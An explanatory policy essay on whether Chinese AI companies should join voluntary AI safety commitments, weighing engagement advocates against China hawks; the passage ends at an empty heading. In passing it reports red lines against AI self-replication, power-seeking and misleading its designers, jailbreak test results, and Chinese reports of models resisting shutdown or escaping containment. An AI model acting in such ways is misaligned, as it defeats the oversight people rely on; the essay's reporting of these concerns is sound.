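# Should Chinese AI Companies Be Included in AI Safety Commitments? Engagement Advocates and China Hawks

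## What is the dispute about, and who takes part in it?

American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023, governments and developers have tried to limit the gravest dangers of these models, such as help with making biological weapons or a system that escapes human control. They have relied heavily on company promises, international summits and meetings of experts. Engagement advocates and China hawks disagree over whether Chinese companies, and the Chinese experts and officials around them, should take part in these arrangements. Engagement advocates want to include them, usually within limits, because the risks cross borders. China hawks put competition with the Chinese state first, and argue that nobody can check a Chinese pledge and that Chinese firms must obey the Communist Party.

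### Promises, laws and treaties

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company about how it will develop and release its models. The best-known set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments or Seoul Commitments, dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories' promises included publishing a safety framework that says which risks the company tests for, what level of risk it finds intolerable and what it will do if a risk reaches that level. A company that breaks these promises damages its reputation, but the commitments give regulators no power to fine it, and it can rewrite promises it finds inconvenient. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did so in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if safety measures fell short, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues,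 2026). In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

Under a law, someone other than the company decides what happens after a breach. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million. New York has a nearly identical act that takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. China also has binding rules, which since August 2023 have required companies offering generative AI services that could sway public opinion there to register their models and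 pass a security assessment. But Zhang and colleagues judge that the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security failures, and focus much less on catastrophic risks.

The United States and China have no treaty on frontier AI. In January 2025 Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, could point to only one relevant agreement between the two governments, in which President Biden and President Xi agreed that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) presents company pledges as a minimum and "not a replacement for regulation". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and prominent voice on AI risk, took the same view when he welcomed the Seoul Commitments.

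Pledges and law are less clearly separated in China. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which ran the domestic pledge of December 2024, is an industry consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its working groups drew up an earlier joint pledge and recommendations in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to that work. A Chinese pledge may therefore be an early draft of a regulation. The state is also involved from the start, which gives critics a reason to doubt that the pledges are voluntary.

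### How Chinese participation came about

Britain forced the question in 2023 by inviting China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Chatham House noted in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) that the invitation caused considerable controversy, and some of the sharpest criticism came from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own Conservative Party. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But the hawks did not all agree. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, also quoted Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher China policy but called the invitation broadly good news.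 He thought China might watch what everyone was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before the conversation had started.

Sunak kept the invitation but let Chinese officials attend only the first day, with the second reserved for like-minded countries. China, the United States and every other country present signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) treated this as an answer both to those who had opposed the invitation and to those who had said China would never agree to anything. In the same speech he announced a separate deal on testing new models before release, which covered only "like-minded governments and AI companies". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of attendees includes Alibaba and Tencent, but the work on testing went ahead without the Chinese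 government.

On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea, the hosts at Seoul, announced the Seoul Commitments, signed by sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the signatories, along with one Chinese company, the model developer Zhipu AI. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and Singer cautions against reading their absence as a lack of interest.

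Seven months later, on 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments, much of which resembles the Seoul text. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in the policy database AGORA, gives a translated list of signatories that includes the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, and two state telecoms companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine.

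Published counts of the Chinese companies on the Seoul list differ because two of the three joined almost nine months after the summit. Singer, writing on 28 January 2025, names Zhipu as the only one. Zhang and colleagues count three among twenty signatories and date all twenty to May 2024. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update on 7 February 2025 that added organisations, but the update note does not name them. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them the same day as Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. All three Chinese companies had also signed the domestic pledge. The other fourteen companies that signed that pledge in December, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, are not on the Seoul list.

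| Date | Pledge | All signatories | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | 16 | 1 (Zhipu) |
| 24 December 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | 17 | 17 |
| 7 February 2025 | Seoul Commitments, enlarged | 20 | 3 (Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI) |
| 26 July 2025 | Chinese commitments, revised | 22, if all 17 earlier signatories carried over | the same 22 |

China sent a vice premier to the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, after sending a vice minister to Bletchley. It signed the final statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement dealt mostly with AI development, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* newsletter faults the summit for producing no concrete safety protocols of the kind agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

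### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

A group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain, the United States and others had set up to study and reduce AI risks. The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

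Eight institutions founded the CnAISDA coalition. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are academic institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are research laboratories. The other two are think tanks under the same ministry that guides the AIIA: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it had played only a small part in international AI policy and also does work for the military industry. They suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for industrial development against the safety specialists.

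The American and British institutes were new government bodies that tested models themselves. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government at home. Some of its members run safety tests, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Singer co-wrote for AI Frontiers later in 2025, reported that the association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its influence comes from its leaders: Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

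It was unclear at first how far the association spoke for the government. CnAISDA held its first large public session on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. There Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, said that the founders had acted "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference calls this the first public confirmation by an official. The statement shows that the state approves of CnAISDA, but not whether anything the association agrees to abroad would bind a ministry or a company. A year later CnAISDA was still chiefly a forum. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that the association's event at the 2026 conference brought together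 more than seventy Chinese and foreign participants to discuss risk assessment and the mutual recognition of standards.

The July 2025 session also produced a revised version of the Chinese pledge, with more on frontier risks and a new commitment to international exchange. Five companies signed for the first time: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. It is unconfirmed whether DeepSeek signed the revised version, because accounts conflict. AI Frontiers lists it as conspicuously absent from the second round. Concordia AI, citing the website of the pledge's organisers, says the five newcomers joined the original seventeen signatories, which included DeepSeek. Both accounts could be true if the website carried over the December names, but neither says it did.

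### Four things "inclusion" can mean

Having Chinese companies sign pledges is only one way to include them, and probably the least demanding for everyone else. A signature from Alibaba or DeepSeek would not require any foreign government to hand over technology or recognise Chinese rules.

Experts can also meet without representing their governments, which diplomats call Track 2 dialogue. The best-known example in AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series led by computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. Participants at its July 2025 meeting in Shanghai jointly called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the call, as did Fu, Yao and Xue of CnAISDA. The Chinese participants are close to government, and included a former vice minister and a State Council adviser. That is much of the appeal for engagement advocates,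 since a warning voiced at these meetings may reach policymakers.

Governments can negotiate with each other directly, without any company signing anything, as they did over the declarations at Bletchley and Paris. The United States and China opened an official dialogue on AI in May 2026. In October, after Xi had met President Trump, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter still treated what would come next as an open question.

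Sharing safety technology raises different problems, because the recipient gets something useful. Shanghai AI Laboratory has already run its tests for frontier risks on Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. US law complicates such sharing. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, on the Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to the organisations named on it. A listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers points out that the line between permitted and restricted exchange is unclear on a technical subject like AI, and expects researchers to keep their distance.

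Many texts in the dispute attack or defend only one of these four. In 2023 Truss objected to giving the Chinese state a seat at a summit, which has little bearing on whether Tencent should publish a safety framework. In a January 2025 article, Singer argued that more Chinese companies should sign safety commitments because the two governments were making no progress. Someone could consistently accept both arguments. Similarly, an expert who is happy to meet Chinese colleagues may refuse to send them software.

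### Who the parties are

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise founded and run by Brian Tse, is the most active engagement advocate on the Chinese side. It attended the Bletchley summit, and Tse signed the Shanghai statement. Its newsletter is a leading English-language source on Chinese AI safety, but Concordia also works with the institutions it covers. For example, it wrote a risk management framework for frontier AI with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

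Singer co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative and convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Carnegie takes no institutional position, so his views are his own. The Oxford analysts work mainly at the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab. These groups know one another well, so agreement among them counts for less than it would among strangers. In July 2025, Concordia, Carnegie, both Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres jointly ran a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination.

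The opposing case comes mainly from Washington. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line towards Beijing, has published arguments for it, as have writers at several other American think tanks. Its main advocate in Congress is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House created in January 2023 with members from both parties. The committee can hold hearings, investigate companies and recommend measures, but it cannot advance legislation itself.

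## Why do engagement advocates want Chinese companies inside?

Engagement advocates argue that a dangerous AI model threatens people everywhere, whoever built it. In the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) describe an individual who uses a model to engineer a pathogen or attack power grids and hospital networks. Safety promises by American companies would not help if that person used a Chinese model. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), adds that even without a malicious user, one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

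The advocates single out China because its developers are close to the frontier. When Singer called for more Chinese signatures in January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, had just released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. He thought the Seoul Commitments would be of limited use without companies from China, one of the two countries that matter most. In May 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) expected Chinese models to catch up soon with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

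Chinese models also tend to have weaker safeguards. Knight and Singer cite US government research that tested models with standard jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safety controls. DeepSeek's models gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, while comparable American systems did so 8 percent of the time. This is a reason to want better safeguards at DeepSeek, but it is weak evidence that a pledge would produce them. One of the tested models, R1-0528, came out five months after DeepSeek signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments.

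### Company pledges as scaffolding

With the two governments deadlocked in January 2025, Singer saw company pledges as "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. He hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments at the Paris summit and publish safety frameworks, but only MiniMax and 01.AI signed.

The Seoul text centers on intolerable levels of risk, or red lines, while the Chinese text puts more weight on data security and open-source models. Singer had already suggested that red lines might be an obstacle, because they could look too restrictive to a government trying to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

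The argument from deadlock weakened somewhat when Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to open an official dialogue, and by then the advocates had shifted to asking for government talks. Knight and Singer want these talks to draw on outside experts, such as members of CnAISDA. Singer's May 2026 article also gives frontier developers a role, but as advisers to the US government. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls for official talks, with Track 2 dialogues for less sensitive subjects. None of these three articles proposes that Chinese companies sign anything. They support including Chinese officials and experts, and support company pledges only indirectly.

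### Contact before agreement

Advocates also argue that talking now makes a later agreement possible. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws this lesson from permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. RAND says earlier contact between the two sides' experts helped make this possible. American experts had no such history with their counterparts in China and Pakistan, and cooperation with those countries faltered even though circumstances tended to favour it. A few nuclear cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and RAND presents the lesson for AI as conditional. But the policy it recommends is modest, consisting of meetings that build relationships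 and restate areas of agreement, without joint projects.

Sheehan, who co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative with Singer, calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. Talks would help each side test its models better and know what the other was doing. He expects that leaders in both countries, if they lacked that knowledge, would assume the other side was sacrificing safety to win the race.

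Sheehan thinks a long conversation with Chinese officials usually reveals whether they have studied a risk and worked on safeguards, even though Americans cannot take their word for it when they say they take the risk "very seriously". Such conversations help Americans judge how competent the Chinese side is, though Sheehan acknowledges that they do not guarantee action.

Some of this contact is well established. CISS says it has held fourteen rounds of Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. The two have also published research on what China and the United States each mean by key terms. The official meeting in Geneva in 2024 went badly partly because it lacked such preparation. Knight and Singer write that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats more concerned with foreign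 policy and chip controls.

### What the scientists agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced much more ambitious proposals. The first meeting, in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, brought together Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. In a statement reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they called for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, independent audits, and spending a third of AI research budgets on safety. They also asked for red lines but did not specify any.

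The second meeting supplied them. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted it in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
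- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are vague, and the scientists themselves asked for methods to turn the lines into tests. Their enforcement plan was more specific. Governments would register the most powerful models and training runs, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met a common standard. A Chinese company would then be included because its own regulator required it, whether or not it had volunteered.

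The next day the participants took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials were enthusiastic. 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments eleven months later, but there is no evidence that it did so because of the meeting. A third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, worked on enforcement. The resulting IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, proposes an international body that could eventually set verification standards, again with market access as a possible reward for compliance.

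At the Seoul summit, Concordia AI urged governments to define concrete limits together and cited the five red lines from Beijing as a model. It also supplies much of the evidence that foreign experts would find serious counterparts in China. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly fifteen Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified eleven key research groups. In July 2026, Concordia AI held a forum in Shanghai where Bengio appeared alongside Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

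*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites two figures from Concordia's 2026 report. Monthly output of safety papers rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

### Finding topics both sides care about

Two papers from 2025, both with Oxford authors, examine what the US and China could usefully discuss and what they could safely share. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models. Researchers read the documents in their original languages, extracted 430 passages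 and labelled each by the risk or governance method it discussed, using categories adapted from AGORA. Two authors then separately rated the overlap in each category as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved disagreements through discussion.

The overlap was strong on some fairly uncontroversial issues. Both countries worried about unreliable systems and users who lack information about the AI they deal with, and both favored using AI to improve safety. The overlap was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. American documents covered how much a model would add to an attacker's ability to build a weapon. CAICT's safety benchmark included hazardous chemicals, but as a type of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

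The overlap was weak on risk assessments and disclosing information. Both practices are central to the Seoul Commitments, so this is awkward for anyone who wants Chinese companies to join. However, the finding may be out of date. The documents predate the Seoul and Chinese pledges, and much of the American evidence came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

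Siddiqui and colleagues assign different topics to different forums. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security, and ways to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and Track 2 dialogues would cover newer ideas such as registering models above a threshold of computing power. They ask one industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, to consider working with Chinese companies. The coalition develops ways to trace where digital content came from. Working with it would bring Chinese companies into an existing Western-led arrangement, but one with little bearing on catastrophic risk.

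### Can the two sides share safety work without sharing capability?

Much safety research is dual-use, meaning it can also make a model more powerful. RAND gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. A developer can turn a test of hacking ability into training material for hacking. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers short of advanced chips.

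Even a pure safety improvement can backfire if it encourages people to take more risks. American officials decided against sharing nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, a more controllable Chinese model might end up in military systems for which it was still too unreliable. RAND argues that even if China's skilled researchers will discover most of these safety techniques anyway, a lead of just a few months could matter. It therefore prefers cooperation on non-technical subjects such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. Americans might learn something about incident reporting, because China's AI regulations already require some form of it.

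In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider whether cooperation in each of four areas of safety work would push forward the world's most advanced capabilities, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

| Area of work | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Opens a way to do harm |
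|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols, which include company safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents, are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Verification means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, which can be done without improving the model. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a rival could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying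 outsiders to find flaws.

Evaluations are harder to share because a good test has to draw out the most a model can do, and the techniques for doing that can also improve the model's performance in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step" is one such technique. Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster, can serve harmful research as well as safety research.

Cooperation on what company pledges should contain ranks as the least dangerous option in the table. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to weigh the benefits. The researchers are also not neutral, since Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and the co-authors include Singer and Bengio.

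The advocates' 2026 articles put testing near the top of the agenda, although evaluations are among the riskier areas. Knight and Singer try to resolve this by separating a test's methods from its contents. The two countries could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and compare laboratory studies that use harmless substitutes to measure whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds. They would keep to themselves the prompts that make models misbehave and the biological knowledge behind the tests. Sheehan accepts that some capability will leak. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. He does not explain how to measure those percentages, and officials would have to judge each case.

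### No chips for safety

Carnegie's writers oppose offering China technology in return for cooperation on safety. In May 2026 Singer rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would loosen export controls on advanced AI chips in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. He also considered a grand bargain to end the wider AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. Sheehan argues that safety is too difficult and changeable a problem for a government to work on half-heartedly as a concession. He would walk away if Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips. Other advocates of engagement have wanted a larger agreement. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) urged President Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China.

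Refusing to trade export controls for safety cooperation protects the controls that China hawks value most and keeps Beijing from using safety as leverage against them. It also means Beijing will cooperate only if it sees some benefit in safety cooperation itself.

### Would Beijing let its companies join?

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that safety rules are another way to hold China back. Washington has already justified export controls and blacklists on national security grounds. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned before the 2026 talks that they could become a new attempt at containment. In July Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept". After the Paris summit, Fu Ying of CnAISDA had similarly accused some countries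 of trying to shut down platforms for collaboration (Fu, 2025, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*).

The suspicion is compatible with real concern about the risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements, quotes a September 2026 text from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. The text warns that AI's development may exceed "human anticipation and control", and discusses reports of models that resisted shutdown or broke out of containment.

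Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets out the clearest terms for Chinese participation. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises her proposal for exchanges on incident reports, testing methods and red-teaming. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. These are one academic's views, not government policy, but Chinese officials have shown interest in arrangements between equals. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in March 2026 Zhou, as chair of a new official working group on AI safety standards, suggested that countries explore recognising one another's test results.

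Beijing has let three companies sign the Seoul Commitments, which give no foreign body the right to inspect a Chinese model. Singer also points out that China often launches its own version of an international project before joining the original. China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. If that pattern holds, the domestic pledge of December 2024 could prepare more companies to sign the Seoul text. Prominent Chinese scientists helped write the Beijing scientists' statement, but the government would find its international audits much harder to accept, because they would give foreigners a say in whether Chinese companies could sell abroad.

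## Why do China hawks object, and what has Washington done?

American critics of engagement write mostly about agreements between governments and about technology that might leak to China. They rarely discuss company pledges, so most of their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a pledge by Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Bad faith

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argue that Beijing takes what it wants from cooperation and then breaks its side of the deal. Their 2024 article in Force Distance Times, *Cooperate or Compete*, relies on four precedents. In 2006 China agreed to put a reactor from the American company Westinghouse at the core of its nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned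 competitor. China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea, but in 2022 the G7 and others unsuccessfully asked it to stop helping banned petroleum products get there. China withheld critical information early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It also made repeated climate pledges while building more coal plants.

They expect Beijing to do the same with AI. It would offer cooperation on safety in return for American technology, sign agreements that slow American companies, break those agreements, and then ask for more concessions. De la Bruyère and Picarsic want democracies to set the norms for AI without China, and say cooperation should be "earned, not assumed".

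These cases apply unevenly to company pledges. Westinghouse shared a reactor design, whereas a company that signs the Seoul Commitments receives no technology, so the case is a better warning about joint safety research. The North Korean case shows a state failing to enforce a rule it had voted for, which matters if Chinese ministries must enforce a pledge. Climate promises are the most similar to voluntary pledges, but the article does not name one that the new coal plants broke. COVID-19 is the most worrying precedent because AI safety also depends on prompt warning of dangers that cross borders.

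*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a technique known as distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge groundless. The six firms include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had both signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. Copying a competitor's model is little evidence of how carefully a company tests its own, but the accusation, if true, is a reason not to take these companies at their word.

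Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, concedes much of the hawks' case in an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. He recalls that in 2015 the US and Chinese governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Kimmel still thinks cooperation can work on risks that threaten both countries. He would leave export controls to the economic talks and accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship.

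### Obedience to the Party

A company that must obey the Communist Party may be unable to keep a promise even if it wants to. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out the legal basis for this worry. A 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation to help with the state's intelligence work, and China's AI rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler admits that practical obstacles slow the military's use of civilian technology, but he sees no legal or political way for a company to refuse the Party.

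If DeepSeek promised not to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the promise would probably not stop the security services from getting that capability when they asked for it. But a duty to help the intelligence services does not prevent DeepSeek from testing whether its model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, and the Party has its own reasons to want that test. Party control could make some pledges more reliable, since the ministry that guides the AIIA could press companies to keep them. The objection is therefore strong when the state wants the dangerous capability for itself, but much weaker when the danger also threatens the state.

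Remler's main concern is the spread of Chinese models, and his remedy requires no Chinese cooperation. He wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, run classified tests and meet allies monthly to share information. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can download them. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three such assessments. Remler also complains that safety research and regulation have concentrated on American developers and given Chinese ones "a free pass". Engagement advocates could make the same complaint, but they would conclude that more Chinese companies should sign the same promises.

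### Incentives to cheat

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubts that Beijing wants a real agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to develop a biological weapon, but he thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind. He puts China eight months behind the United States, close enough to hope to catch up, and expects it to reject any agreement that would slow it down. If China did sign one, he thinks that nobody could verify it and that China would be unlikely to keep it.

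McGuire would accept a dialogue confined to safety, but only if it were paired with export controls tight enough to extend the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. Beijing might then want limits on American models badly enough to accept limits on its own. However, a longer lead would not make an agreement easier to check. McGuire says Beijing would fear detection by superior American models, but does not explain how those models would detect anything. The export controls could also confirm the Chinese suspicion that safety talks are a form of containment.

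Others worry that talks could produce a binding agreement that China would later abandon or secretly break. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, supports dialogue, a crisis hotline and voluntary norms, but opposes binding limits. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the tonnage of battleships. By the time Japan pulled out in 1934, the other signatories had spent years organising their navies around the treaty's limits. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

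Both treaties placed legal limits on states. A voluntary pledge is much easier to leave, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its promise to pause development. R Street's position is therefore compatible with Chinese companies signing pledges, although the institute does not propose this. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was more sceptical. Before the September summit, its paper *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) advised officials to doubt that guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify would constrain China, and to judge the summit by whether Beijing had carried out its earlier commitments.

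Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most sweeping objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American companies would have to comply because of the rule of law. They oppose any agreement and would deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent.

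Part of this argument does apply to company pledges. California can now fine a large developer that does not follow its own published safety framework, while a Chinese company faces no such penalty under the Seoul Commitments. But California's law applies whether or not Chinese companies sign any pledge, so excluding them would not remove the imbalance.

Talks can also help a government that expects the other side to cheat. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials say safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

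### Who writes the rules

China hawks also suspect Beijing of using safety diplomacy to build institutions it controls. Their main example is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

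Dodge and Hochberg call the organisation a "parallel-institution play" that would challenge the American and British safety institutes and let Beijing set the rules. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article, based on one author's conversation with it.) Roytburg's description makes the comparison with the safety institutes look doubtful, because those institutes test frontier models, while China has pitched the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI. Still, an organisation that distributes technology can win influence over rules. Remler adds that Beijing promotes the United Nations as the main venue for AI governance because it can build coalitions of developing countries there.

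This is a reason to be careful about joining Chinese-led bodies or recognising Chinese safety standards, but a poor reason to keep Chinese companies out of the Seoul Commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI accepted a text that Britain and South Korea had put forward. Such companies would have only Chinese-led arrangements to join if Western governments turned them away.

### What members of Congress have said

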